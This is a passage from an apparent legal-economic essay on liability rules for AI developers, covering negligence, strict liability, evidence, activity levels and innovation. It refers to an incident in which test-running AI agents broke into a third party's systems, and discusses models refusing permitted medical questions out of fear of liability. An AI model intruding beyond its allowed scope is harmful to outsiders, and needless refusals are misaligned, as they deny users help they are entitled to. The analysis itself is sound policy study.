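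Once a claimant has shown clear carelessness, courts often accept weaker proof that it caused the harm. *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) resembles the dosing case. A naval hospital told a patient to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to prove that the excess dose, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi, who wrote *The Costs of Accidents*, ruled that if conduct is careless because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows, a court may conclude that the carelessness caused it. In an earlier case, a shipping company had to pay full damages because its captain didn't try to rescue a sailor last seen more than five hours earlier, although a search might well have found nobody.

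The patient in the dosing case could use the same reasoning about the missing month of tests. But this reasoning helps only after the patient has proved that the developer was careless, which is what the patient has the least evidence for.

### Inferring carelessness from the model's behavior

In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the staff had done wrong, but the court ruled for him because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses when people are careful. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

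Some courts infer negligence from the accident itself only if the defendant had exclusive control over whatever caused the injury. That requirement is hard to meet with chatbots, since the user writes the question and a deployer may write the instructions. Other courts consider whether accidents of that type ordinarily result from carelessness by people in the defendant's position. Law professor Anat Lior gave Axios the example of an autonomous car running a red light, which alone lets a court reasonably infer fault.

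Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop this into a malfunction rule for AI. A claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a plainly faulty way would get the question of breach to the jury, which could find the developer careless without further evidence but would not have to. In a stronger version, the malfunction would shift the burden of persuasion, so the jury would have to find the developer careless unless the developer proved that it had probably taken reasonable care. The choice matters most when records are missing or the evidence is evenly balanced, because the claimant could still lose under the weaker version but would win under the stronger one.

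Whether a jury may infer breach then depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests including behavior that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. The break-in clearly qualifies, so Hugging Face could take the question of breach to a jury with little more than its own logs and proof that the agents were OpenAI's. It would still need to persuade the court that OpenAI had a duty to protect it from cleanup costs, because the inference covers only breach.

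Ramakrishnan would also include behavior that violates a clear safety expectation, and the dosing case depends on this. Developers warn users that chatbots make mistakes. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, argues that consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect all risk to be eliminated, so an AI can cause harm without having malfunctioned. That is right in general, but a standard warning should not defeat the dosing claim, because someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes can still expect not to be told a dose ten times the one printed on the packet.

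Suppose a user tells a chatbot about nausea and a vague stomach ache. The chatbot suggests a stomach bug and the user stays at home, but the real cause is appendicitis. A good doctor given only the same description might have said the same. The malfunction rule does not apply, because the answer was wrong but not plainly faulty.

The two mistakes should be treated differently because one is stronger statistical evidence of carelessness than the other. Suppose one developer in five is careless and all developers' chatbots get equal use. If careless developers' models make dosing errors of this size ten times as often as careful developers' models, about 71 percent of such errors come from careless developers, and a jury could reasonably infer carelessness from one. If careless developers' models miss appendicitis only twice as often, just 33 percent of the misses come from careless developers,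 so a jury that inferred carelessness from a miss would be wrong two times out of three.

The appendicitis patient would have to show more, such as that this model missed appendicitis far more often than its competitors. So the rule is least useful to the claimants who have the most trouble with evidence. Ramakrishnan accepts that victims of egregious malfunctions could probably find proof anyway. The rule would mainly spare them expense and uncertainty, and so raise the settlement they could get. That could determine whether a patient with a $50,000 claim sues.

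Hiller and Sewell's *Presumptions of AI Malfunction* goes further for generative AI in critical areas of life. It proposes that courts presume a malfunction in certain opaque systems unless the developer or vendor rebuts the presumption. This could greatly help the appendicitis patient. But if rebutting the presumption meant explaining an individual answer, careful developers would often fail, and the rule would amount to strict liability.

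Easier inferences also give claimants less reason to investigate and expose what a company did, because they can win without doing so. In other industries, such investigations have helped bring about recalls. Ramakrishnan expects the incentive to investigate to weaken only slightly, because proof of bad conduct still brings higher damages, including punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a defendant.

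### The EU's abandoned directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept fault as the basis of liability but changed the rules of evidence to make claims easier to prove. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, describes two main changes. National courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage, and could have presumed causation in some cases.

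The presumption would have applied if the victim showed that somebody was at fault for breaking an obligation relevant to the harm, and that a causal link with the AI's performance was reasonably likely. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), the defendant could have rebutted it, for example by proving that something else had caused the damage. In *New EU liability rules on AI*, the barrister Lucy McCormick (2022) called the presumption a "comparatively mild tool" relative to a full reversal of the burden of proof.

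In the dosing case, the proposed directive would have spared the patient only from having to show that better testing would have caught the error. The patient would still have had to prove fault, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal. The disclosure orders were meant to help with that, but they covered only high-risk systems, while the rules on the burden of proof covered all AI (EU Law Analysis, 2023). *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their intended use in areas such as education, employment and critical infrastructure. A general-purpose chatbot would probably not have counted as high-risk just because somebody asked it about medicine. A 2024 study for the Parliament recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI.

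In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "No foreseeable agreement", as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) reported. The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticized European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's future had not looked bright before the summit either. The European Parliament's internal market committee also opposed the directive, calling it premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. The EU's new product liability directive has its own disclosure duties and presumptions, but they help only people who claim that a product was defective.

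### What strict liability leaves to prove

Under strict liability, the patient does not have to prove anything about missing tests and databases. The appendicitis patient gains even more if the rule does not require proof of a defect, because it no longer matters that a careful developer's model might have made the same mistake. Both patients must still prove that the model caused the harm, which is sometimes the hardest thing to prove.

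A claimant may be unable to prove that the harm would not have happened anyway. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people with appendicitis that they have a stomach bug. They all wait, and every appendix bursts. Sixty of them would have waited just as long without the chatbot, but nobody can tell which 60, so the chance that the chatbot harmed any given claimant is 40 percent. Courts usually require more than 50 percent, so all 100 lose, and the developer pays nothing for the 40 injuries it caused. If only 40 would have waited anyway, all 100 win, and the developer pays for 40 injuries it did not cause. Courts could avoid both errors by awarding each claimant a share of the damages equal to the probability of causation, but they have generally done so only in a few special fields.

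The suicide cases raise the same problem. As part of its defense in the Raine case, OpenAI alleges that the teenager already had a mental illness. Under strict liability, a developer could still argue that a user would have died even without the chatbot.

Strict liability might even make causation harder to prove. When judges relax the requirement to prove causation, as Calabresi did, they usually rely on strong evidence that the defendant was careless. Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove carelessness, so they have no such evidence to offer. Ramakrishnan expects that judges would then either take carelessness into account without admitting it or, more speculatively, dismiss more cases because causation wasn't proved.

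A third party may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI's staff made the connection. If the agents had been running on a model that anyone can download, there might have been no developer with records to check. American courts met a similar problem with DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who had taken it in pregnancy. Many victims could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken, so in 1980 California's highest court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. This would work poorly for AI agents because DES pills were practically identical, while one developer's agents may be far more likely to break into computers than another's. Dividing damages by market share would then charge the safer developer too much.

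### Whether it pays to look for danger

Much of the evidence in these cases exists only if a developer chose to test for a danger or investigate a strange result, and liability rules also affect that choice.

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analyzed when each rule gives a potential injurer an incentive to learn how dangerous its activity is. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarize the results as showing that strict liability gives the injurer the right incentive to learn. Under negligence, the incentive depends on the details of the rule, including whether a court counts the failure to learn against the injurer.

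Suppose a new agent has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous and a 70 percent chance of being fairly safe. Without precautions, a dangerous agent causes $40 million of expected harm and a safe one $2 million. Precautions cost $15 million and cut the expected harm to $5 million and $1 million, so they are worth taking only if the agent is dangerous. A test would show whether it is. The table shows the developer's expected costs in millions of dollars, excluding the price of the test.

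| Rule | Without the test | With the test | Most the developer would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 13.4 | 7.4 | 6 |
| Negligence, judged by the actual danger | 12 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

The test also saves society $6 million, so a strictly liable developer values it correctly. If a court judges precautions by how dangerous the agent really was, the developer values the test slightly too much, because it ignores the harm that victims still bear when the developer has met the standard. If the court considers only what the developer knew, the developer can avoid liability by not testing, because an untested agent does not look dangerous enough to justify $15 million of precautions. Courts can prevent this by treating the failure to run a worthwhile test as careless in itself. But a claimant would then have to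 show that the test was worth running, perhaps for a danger that nobody had documented.

The example assumes that victims can prove their case whether or not the developer ran the test. Ramakrishnan worries that they often cannot, since a company's own research may be the best evidence that its product can cause a certain harm and that the company knew it. Suppose that only a quarter of valid claims succeed without the test results and all of them succeed with the results. Without the test, the developer's cost falls to $3.35 million under strict liability and to $3 million under negligence judged by the actual danger. Running the test would raise these to $7.4 million and $4.5 million. The developer now prefers not to test under either rule. The disincentive is stronger under strict liability because a developer that finds a danger and takes proper precautions must still pay victims, who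 can use the test results to prove their claims, whereas under negligence it would not be liable.

Negligence discourages research more in another way, because an internal memo warning of a danger can decide a negligence case. Under strict liability, the memo matters mainly for punitive damages and for what juries award for pain and suffering. Which rule discourages research more therefore depends on what victims find hard to prove. In the dosing case, the transcript shows what the chatbot did, so strict liability probably discourages research less. If victims cannot easily trace the harm to a particular model, strict liability probably discourages research more. It could even lead a developer to release a model for download instead of running it on its own servers, where the developer would keep logs. Under negligence, choosing the riskier form of release without a good reason would at least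 count against the developer in court.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability, and they cite nuclear security research in which judges, attorneys and insurers agreed that good records of risk management can do this. That is plausible for a company that acts on what it finds, but a record of warnings followed by inaction increases liability. OpenAI's public account of the weeks before the intrusion may have this effect.

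### Reporting, privilege and outside evaluation

California and New York already require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents. Mandatory reporting stops a company from hiding what it knows, but on its own it gives the company another reason not to find out. Ramakrishnan's suggestions for legislatures would counter this by making a developer that lost a tort case pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent evaluators to look for risks of that kind. In the example, a strictly liable developer would run the test if skipping it carried an expected penalty of more than about $4 million plus the price of the test. But these penalties depend on a successful lawsuit, so they are weakest where victims cannot prove causation.

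A legislature could instead make safety research privileged, so that claimants could not use it in court. American law similarly protects hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors. Companies would no longer fear that their test results would be used against them, but under negligence, claimants would lose the evidence they need to prove breach. Privilege fits strict liability better, because claimants do not need to know what the company's researchers thought. Even then, it should cover the researchers' analysis but not the underlying logs, which may be the only proof of what an agent did.

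Outside evaluation has an advantage over both, because the developer no longer decides whether anyone investigates. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation software, where regulators require and audit detailed documentation, and argue that this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. AI evaluators, however, have mostly worked at the developer's invitation. METR's agreed scope left out OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face intrusion, which a court deciding a negligence claim would most want to know about. An evaluator with a legal right of access and funding from a source other than the developer could investigate that as well. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation of this kind is necessary whichever liability rule courts adopt.

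## Activity levels and benefits to others

The best-known economic argument for strict liability is that negligence lets activity levels rise too high. An activity level is how much of a risky activity someone carries out, as opposed to how much care they take each time. Courts in negligence cases rarely ask how many agents a developer should have run, so better evidence helps much less with that question than with deciding how carefully the developer ran an agent.

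### Shavell's result

Shavell made this argument in the 1980 article that also dealt with victims' care. He considered an injurer, here a developer, whose potential victims are strangers who cannot protect themselves. Even when the developer takes due care, some expected harm remains. Under negligence, a careful developer does not pay for that harm and so has no financial reason to consider it. The developer therefore continues the activity as long as it is worth more than the precautions cost. Under strict liability, the developer continues only as long as the activity is worth more than the precautions and the remaining harm together. This is also the socially optimal point to stop, provided that the developer receives all the benefits of the activity and can pay for all the harm.

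In the worked example, full care for an agent deployment cost $18 million and left $10 million of expected harm. Suppose the deployment is worth $24 million to the developer. Under negligence, the developer gains $6 million and goes ahead. Under strict liability, the deployment would cost it $28 million, so it drops the plan. Strict liability gives the better result here because the deployment would cause society a net loss of $4 million. The same reasoning applies to the number of deployments. If the first is worth $40 million, the second $30 million and the third $24 million, a careful developer launches all three under negligence but only the first two under strict liability.

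In symbols, suppose a developer makes *y* deployments worth *b(y)* in total, and each costs *x* in precautions and causes expected harm of *p(x)* × *H*. Society does best when the developer maximizes

*b(y)* − *y* × (*x* + *p(x)* × *H*).

A strictly liable developer maximizes this. A careful developer under negligence leaves out the last term and maximizes *b(y)* − *y* × *x*, so it chooses too large a *y*.

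When the injurer sells something under a negligence rule, the price leaves out the harm that careful sellers still cause, so people buy too much. In Shavell's taxi example, careful drivers owe nothing for the pedestrians they still hit, and competition pushes fares down to the cost of careful driving. Passengers then take more rides than they would if fares included the cost of the injuries. The price of an AI agent's work would likewise leave out losses to third parties.

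The argument changes when victims can also choose how much to expose themselves to the risk. Under strict liability, careful victims get full compensation, so they have no financial reason to reduce their exposure. Shavell proved that no liability rule can give both sides the right activity level, because each side would have to bear the whole loss and damages can only move the loss from one to the other. A tax could solve this. If careful developers paid the state $10 million per deployment and victims bore their own losses, both sides would face the full cost. However, the state would have to estimate the harm in advance, whereas a court applying strict liability can measure it afterward.

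The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on whose activity it is more important to limit. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) argues that it is usually the injurer's. One reason is that people avoid serious physical injury whether or not they would be compensated for it. Shavell concedes that this reason does not cover damage to property, which is closer to the harm in the break-in case. But the 1980 article also argues that strict liability is most attractive when victims are only doing something routine, and this applies to property damage too. Hugging Face was hosting files on the internet, and it would make no sense to encourage companies to go offline to avoid stray agents.

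Courts could also reduce activity under negligence by demanding more care than the Hand formula requires. In the example, an extra layer of isolation cost $4 million and prevented only $2 million of harm. If courts required it, a careful deployment would cost the developer $22 million, so a deployment worth $20 million would not happen. That would save society $8 million. But the deployment worth $24 million would still go ahead, and society would lose $6 million on it instead of $4 million.

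### What counts as activity for a general-purpose model

A driver's activity level is mostly the number of miles driven. A developer of general-purpose models makes several similar decisions, some of which would be easier for a court to review than others. Shavell points out that the activity level matters only because courts leave it out of due care. If a court will review a decision as a question of care, negligence can control it, and the argument for strict liability is weaker. The table gives a rough assessment.

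| Decision | What "more activity" means | Would a court review it as care? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | More or larger training runs | Rarely, except for how the developer contained a particular run |
| Release | More models offered to outsiders | Sometimes, if the model was clearly too dangerous |
| Form of release | Offering a model for download as well as through the developer's own servers | Probably, because there is a safer option to compare it with |
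| Volume of use | More agent-hours | Very unlikely |
| Domains | Entering medicine, finance or security | Sometimes, if the model was unfit for that use |
| Internal deployment | More work done by models inside the company | Particular decisions yes, the total amount no |

Scholars disagree most about release. Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil argues that negligence concerns only marginal precautions. If a model injures someone through behavior that "current science cannot predict or prevent", the developer omitted no reasonable precaution, so the claim fails.

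Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all, though the club won because the risk was small. Ramakrishnan adds that jury instructions are broad and do not distinguish between activity and care. A developer that told a jury its model's behavior was impossible to prevent would risk punitive damages, and Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defense.

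Ramakrishnan is probably right about releases that are plainly unjustified, such as that of a drug too harmful for anyone. But the deployment in the example is a much closer case, since it costs society $28 million and is worth $24 million. To recognize that it should not have happened, a court would need quite accurate estimates of both its value to the developer and the harm it was likely to cause. Courts don't second-guess most decisions of this kind. Ramakrishnan's own example is a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier, and few judges would let a jury find that careless. A developer makes a similar choice when it runs a hacking test with 1,200 agents, though 300 would have given it nearly as much information.

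Even if a court could judge each developer's activity, too many firms might still enter the industry under a negligence rule, a point Shavell credits to the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky. Five frontier developers might each show that their own releases were reasonable, even though the fifth added a good deal of risk and a model much like the other four. Under strict liability, the fifth developer would have to consider whether its model would earn enough to cover the harm it was likely to cause.

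*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* identifies another kind of decision, the choice between a safer and a riskier way of doing much the same thing, such as keeping a poodle or a rottweiler, and argues that courts applying negligence do too little to discourage the riskier choice. An AI equivalent would be letting an agent run commands on a live system instead of having it propose them for a person to approve. This kind of choice is better suited to court review than the volume of use, because a claimant can point to a specific alternative and show that it would have prevented the harm.

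The activity-level argument is strongest for internal deployment. According to Ramakrishnan, developers use their most powerful models internally mainly to speed up AI research, and also to test and monitor other models. They might eventually use them to trade on financial markets. Nobody buys an internal test run, so the risk to outsiders cannot be included in a price, and no customer can object to it. Under negligence, a developer that has met the standard of care does not pay for any harm that still results. The Hugging Face intrusion came from this kind of use. A court could easily ask whether OpenAI should have resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but it would have no basis for deciding how much of this testing OpenAI should do in a year.

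### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

The activity-level argument is weaker when the victims are the developer's own customers. In Shavell's model, a customer who knows the risk adds it to the price. If a meal costs $20 and carries 50 cents of expected harm from food poisoning, an informed diner treats it as costing $20.50 and so eats out the right number of times, even if a careful restaurant pays for none of that harm. Under strict liability, the restaurant charges $20.50 and the diner makes the same choice.

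Strict liability and negligence give different results when customers misjudge the risk. Under negligence, a diner who thinks restaurants are perfectly safe eats out too often. Under strict liability, the price includes the risk whether or not the diner knows about it. Chatbot users probably misjudge the risk of using chatbots too, which favors strict liability.

This matters more when the remaining harm is large relative to the value of the service. In the dosing case with the higher error rate, the check against a drug database left $1 million of harm a year, or 2 cents a question. Hardly anyone would stop asking about medicines if each answer cost 2 cents more, so the choice of rule would have almost no effect on the number of questions. It would still matter a great deal to the patients who got hurt, because it would affect whether they were compensated.

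Strict liability can even slightly increase users' overuse of a product. Shavell shows this with power mowers. If the manufacturer pays for accidents, the mower's price correctly includes their cost, but the owner has no financial reason to mow less often. The same is true of a flat-fee chatbot subscription, since someone who asks a thousand medical questions a month pays no more than someone who asks one. This is a minor concern for physical injuries.

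Large corporate customers can also protect themselves by contract. A pharmacy chain that builds a chatbot on a developer's model can demand test results or a promise that the developer will cover certain losses.

Prices and contracts do not protect third parties. Weil points out that developers, deployers and users get the benefits of an AI system, while many of the harms fall on third parties. Informing customers better would do little to help, because a well-informed customer might prefer a riskier agent that is cheaper or finishes more tasks.

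### Benefits that the developer does not collect

The argument so far assumes that the developer or its paying customers receive all the benefits of the activity. If some benefits go to other people, strict liability can stop activities that are worth having.

Suppose the $24 million deployment also brings $7 million of benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. For example, an agent might find and report flaws in free software, which would protect everyone who uses it. The deployment is now worth $31 million and costs $28 million, so society gains $3 million if it goes ahead. The developer would go ahead under negligence but still not under strict liability, because it would then receive $24 million and pay $28 million.

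When deployments have external benefits, negligence does better than strict liability in some cases but not all. With $7 million of external benefits, a deployment is worth having if the developer values it at more than $21 million. Developers go ahead with deployments they value at more than $18 million under negligence, and more than $28 million under strict liability. Negligence therefore allows some bad deployments, those valued between $18 million and $21 million, while strict liability prevents some good ones, those valued between $21 million and $28 million. If the possible deployments are spread evenly over this range, the losses from strict liability's mistakes are over five times as large.

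An external benefit of only $3 million would reverse the result. On these assumptions, the two rules do equally well when the external benefit is $5 million, half of the harm that remains after full care. When it is $10 million, equal to the remaining harm, negligence leads to no mistakes.

This last case is close to Keith Hylton's theory of when each rule applies. Hylton (2008), *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, argues that the choice depends on how far people impose risks on one another and how far an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, go to others. Hylton (2006), *Liability Externalities and the Law*, explains that negligence usually applies where external costs and benefits roughly balance, and strict liability where the costs far outweigh the benefits. On this view, negligence governs driving because the risks are mutual, as in Fletcher's argument, and drivers also provide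 some benefit to others on the road by deterring robbers. Stein (2017), *The Domain of Torts*, also argues that benefits shape liability more than scholars have recognized, with different rules for people pursuing private and public benefits.

Ramakrishnan applies the objection to AI, comparing general-purpose models to computers or the internet, which have brought large benefits to people who never paid their inventors. Ramakrishnan also mentions that models anyone can download let independent researchers study their safety and may keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

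However, not every large benefit is external. Hylton (2006) points out that patients often gain far more from medical treatment than they pay, but they know this and would pay more if they had to, so the demand for treatment already reflects the benefit. If such gains counted as external benefits, Hylton notes, food would have enormous external benefits too. Many uses of AI models are like medical treatment in this way. If an agent saves a law firm $1 million a year, the developer can raise the price to cover its liability and the firm will still buy. The objection rests on benefits to outsiders and on some benefits to users that the developer cannot charge for, such as those from a free chatbot. These may be large, but there is no good estimate of them for frontier models, or of the harm that would remain if developers took due care.

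The objection also assumes that a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm it causes, but some victims cannot prove causation and others suffer losses that courts do not compensate. If victims recovered only half of their losses, full care would cost the developer $23 million, and the $24 million deployment would be profitable even under strict liability. But the developer would choose basic care, which would cost it only $20 million, and society would gain $1 million instead of $3 million. Incomplete damages are a poor way to encourage useful deployments because they also reduce care.

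### Refusals and the choice of markets

Developers also decide which requests a model should refuse, and they have substantial control over this through both training on examples and writing principles that help generate training data. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. A developer that must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves may make the model refuse far too often. Its interests are closer to society's if it pays only when giving the answer was unjustified.

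Accidental overdoses, unlike deliberate self-harm, are unintended harms, and they create the same incentive. Suppose users ask a million difficult dosing questions. If the model answers, its mistakes injure 10 people who would otherwise have been fine. If it refuses, 30 people who would have been fine with an answer guess the dose and injure themselves. Answering therefore prevents a net 20 injuries. But if each injury costs $50,000, a strictly liable developer pays $500,000 when the model answers and probably nothing when it refuses, because tort law seldom makes anyone pay for failing to give advice. Under negligence, the developer should not have to pay in either case because answering was reasonable, and it can let the model answer to keep users happy.

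The same problem arises with reasonable but mistaken diagnoses, as in the appendicitis case. Ramakrishnan expects that making developers pay for every such mistake would discourage them from offering diagnostic help at all.

Competition should limit these refusals. People who want medical answers can leave a chatbot that will not give them, and a developer could charge more for a service that answers more of their questions. In the example, $500,000 spread over a million questions is 50 cents a question, which many users would pay for a reliable answer. Over-refusal is therefore most likely in free and flat-fee services, where a developer earns little or nothing extra from answering one more hard question. A large share of ordinary users rely on these services.

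Negligence may also lead developers to make their models refuse too much, because courts make mistakes and even a successful defense is expensive. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic's constitution for its models, a statement of how they should behave, already warns against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". Judges in a negligence system can respond by dismissing weak claims early, for instance by ruling that a developer has no duty of care in a certain kind of case. Under strict liability, a finding that the developer behaved reasonably would not end the case.

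Liability also affects which markets developers enter. Ramakrishnan argues that consumer chatbots carry much more legal risk than equally profitable services for businesses, partly because many consumers have mental health problems. Strict liability would therefore push developers toward business customers. This shift is a distortion only to the extent that consumer chatbots have benefits that developers cannot charge for. If they have no such benefits and injure more people for the same revenue, a good liability rule should move resources out of them.

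Another of Ramakrishnan's examples is more troubling for strict liability. A developer gives a university a copy of its model to adapt for diagnosing rare diseases, the university adapts it carelessly, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. A broad strict liability rule would make the developer pay too. The developer cannot easily foresee what every partner will do with a general-purpose model, and it may earn very little from the university, so it could reasonably decide not to share the model with hospitals and universities.

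### Subsidies and narrower rules

Supporters of strict liability usually respond to the problem of external benefits by suggesting that they be paid for separately. Ramakrishnan quotes Shavell and Weil as proposing subsidies for activities that benefit others. In the example, a grant of $7 million would raise the developer's income to $31 million, so the developer would go ahead even under strict liability. It would still have a reason to take every worthwhile precaution.

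Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work. Nobody can predict all the uses of a general-purpose model, so nobody can calculate the right subsidy. A general grant also wouldn't discourage refusals, since the developer would still save $500,000 by refusing the dosing questions. The government would have to pay for particular kinds of answers in particular circumstances, which would be very hard to administer. No such program is likely soon, and courts have to choose a rule now.

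These are good objections to relying on subsidies to fix refusals, but they are less convincing for decisions about whether to release or run something. Governments already pay for research and could, for instance, pay developers to look for flaws in free software. Negligence also works much like a subsidy, because it relieves the careful developer of liability for $10 million of harm and leaves victims to bear it. That relief depends on how dangerous the activity remains after due care, not on its benefits to others. A dangerous deployment with no external benefits therefore gets the full $10 million of relief, compared with almost nothing for a safe one with large external benefits.

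Strict liability could instead apply only to harm to third parties. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design takes this approach. It would make a developer liable when its model injures a third party through conduct that would be a tort if a person did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct. Dosing and diagnosis questions would mostly stay under negligence, so the worry about refusals would largely disappear. Developers might still make their agents too cautious about touching anything that belongs to a stranger, but people who give agents access to their computers probably want a fair amount of this caution.

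Strict liability could also apply only to activities that leave a large risk even when done carefully. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing frontier AI to blasting and keeping a tiger, which remain dangerous to others despite care. American courts also ask whether such an activity is uncommon, though Shavell wants them to drop that condition. The economic reason for focusing on danger is that negligence wrongly allows few deployments when care leaves little risk. If full care left $1 million of expected harm in the example instead of $10 million, negligence would wrongly allow only deployments worth between $18 million and $19 million, too few to justify a special rule.

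Ramakrishnan points out that dangerous capabilities can also have large external benefits. A model that is good at breaking into computers is also good at finding weaknesses before criminals do. Once many such models exist, releasing another might help defenders more than attackers, and strict liability would not account for that. This is a serious objection to strict liability for every release of a model with dangerous skills. It is a weaker objection to strict liability for break-ins by a developer's own agents, because the developer can usually do the defensive work without letting the agents into a stranger's network.

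### Does liability reduce innovation?

Two studies of other industries suggest that liability can encourage or discourage innovation, depending on how large it is and who has to pay.

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared manufacturers' research spending with the cost of product liability insurance in "Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation" (1993). At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more product research and more new products. For a firm with average liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent. At very high levels, the effect was negative. Companies probably respond to liability at first by designing safer products, but give up on some products when the costs become too high.

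Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo describe a case of the second kind in "When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?" (2022). Around 1990, a company called Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent millions of dollars defending itself, and lawsuits over silicone breast implants soon added to suppliers' fears. Several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these events. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to patents for the other devices, while patents for the materials themselves did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress gave suppliers of such materials special protection from lawsuits.

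Vaccines are a similar case. Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that after Congress shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits, vaccine research flourished, several new vaccines reached the market and prices partly stabilized. The benefits of vaccines to others are unusually clear, since vaccinated people are less likely to spread infection. But Congress also set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault.

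None of this evidence directly shows what would happen if courts replaced negligence with strict liability for AI. Viscusi and Moore compared industries with different liability costs, not different legal rules, and industries differ in many other ways. The implant study has a much better comparison group, but it measures the effect of suppliers' fear of being sued, and courts mostly did not hold those suppliers liable. It also counts patents, which do not show whether the lost inventions would have been safe or useful.

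The implant study probably applies best to developers that supply models to other companies. DuPont could stop supplying implant makers at almost no cost, because they were a tiny part of its business. A developer that earns a few thousand dollars from a medical startup, and faces liability for every patient the startup harms, has the same reason to stop supplying it. The startup would suffer most, as the implant makers did. A rule that made the deployer pay first, and the developer only for faults in the model itself, would reduce this risk.

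The activity-level argument for strict liability applies less well to a frontier developer's main products, which the developer cannot abandon so easily. Weil argues that fears about innovation are overstated, because developers will have strong reasons to invest in AI even if they pay for all the harm it causes. That is plausible, but it weakens the activity-level argument. If a release is worth $200 million to a developer, adding $10 million of liability will not stop it, even if society would be better off without it. The choice of rule would then mostly affect marginal projects, such as a riskier version of a product, an extra round of internal tests or entry into a barely profitable market.

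## When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

The developer in the worked example could always pay for the $1,000 million of harm its agent might cause, but many real companies could not. A defendant is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Under the US Superfund law, which makes companies pay for cleaning up toxic sites, the federal government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. Akey and Appel note in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2020) that all three filed for bankruptcy and that the government recovered only a fraction of its claims.

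A company can't lose more than its assets, so it will treat any larger harm as if it were equal to them. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects how much care injurers take and how much they engage in the risky activity under strict liability and negligence.

### How limited assets change care

Write *A* for the developer's assets, and suppose that *A* is smaller than the harm *H*. After an accident, a strictly liable developer loses *A*, and the victims bear the rest. The developer therefore minimizes

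*x* + *p(x)* × *A*

where society would want it to minimize *x* + *p(x)* × *H*. Each cut in the probability of an accident now saves the developer less than it saves society, so the developer stops adding precautions too early. The fewer assets it has, the earlier it stops, and with very few it takes no precautions at all.

Under negligence, a developer that takes due care owes nothing. The developer compares the cost of due care with the lowest combined cost of lesser care and expected damages. Due care is clearly cheaper when the developer can pay in full, because it removes the liability altogether, while under strict liability the same care only makes liability less likely. The developer's assets can therefore fall some way below the harm before it gives up due care.

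The table applies this to the worked example, with full care as the standard of due care. It assumes, as Shavell does, that spending on care does not reduce the assets available to pay damages. The amounts are the developer's expected costs in millions of dollars.

| Assets | Rule | No care | Basic care | Full care | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Strict liability | 30 | 22 | 24 | Basic |
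| 600 | Negligence | 30 | 22 | 18 | Full |
| 300 | Strict liability | 15 | 16 | 21 | None |
| 300 | Negligence | 15 | 16 | 18 | None |

Going from basic to full care costs $8 million. Under strict liability, full care cuts the developer's chance of losing everything from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is worth $8 million only if the developer has at least $800 million. Under negligence, full care eliminates that 2 percent chance, so it is worth the money to a developer with $400 million. A developer with less than about $333 million takes no care under either rule.

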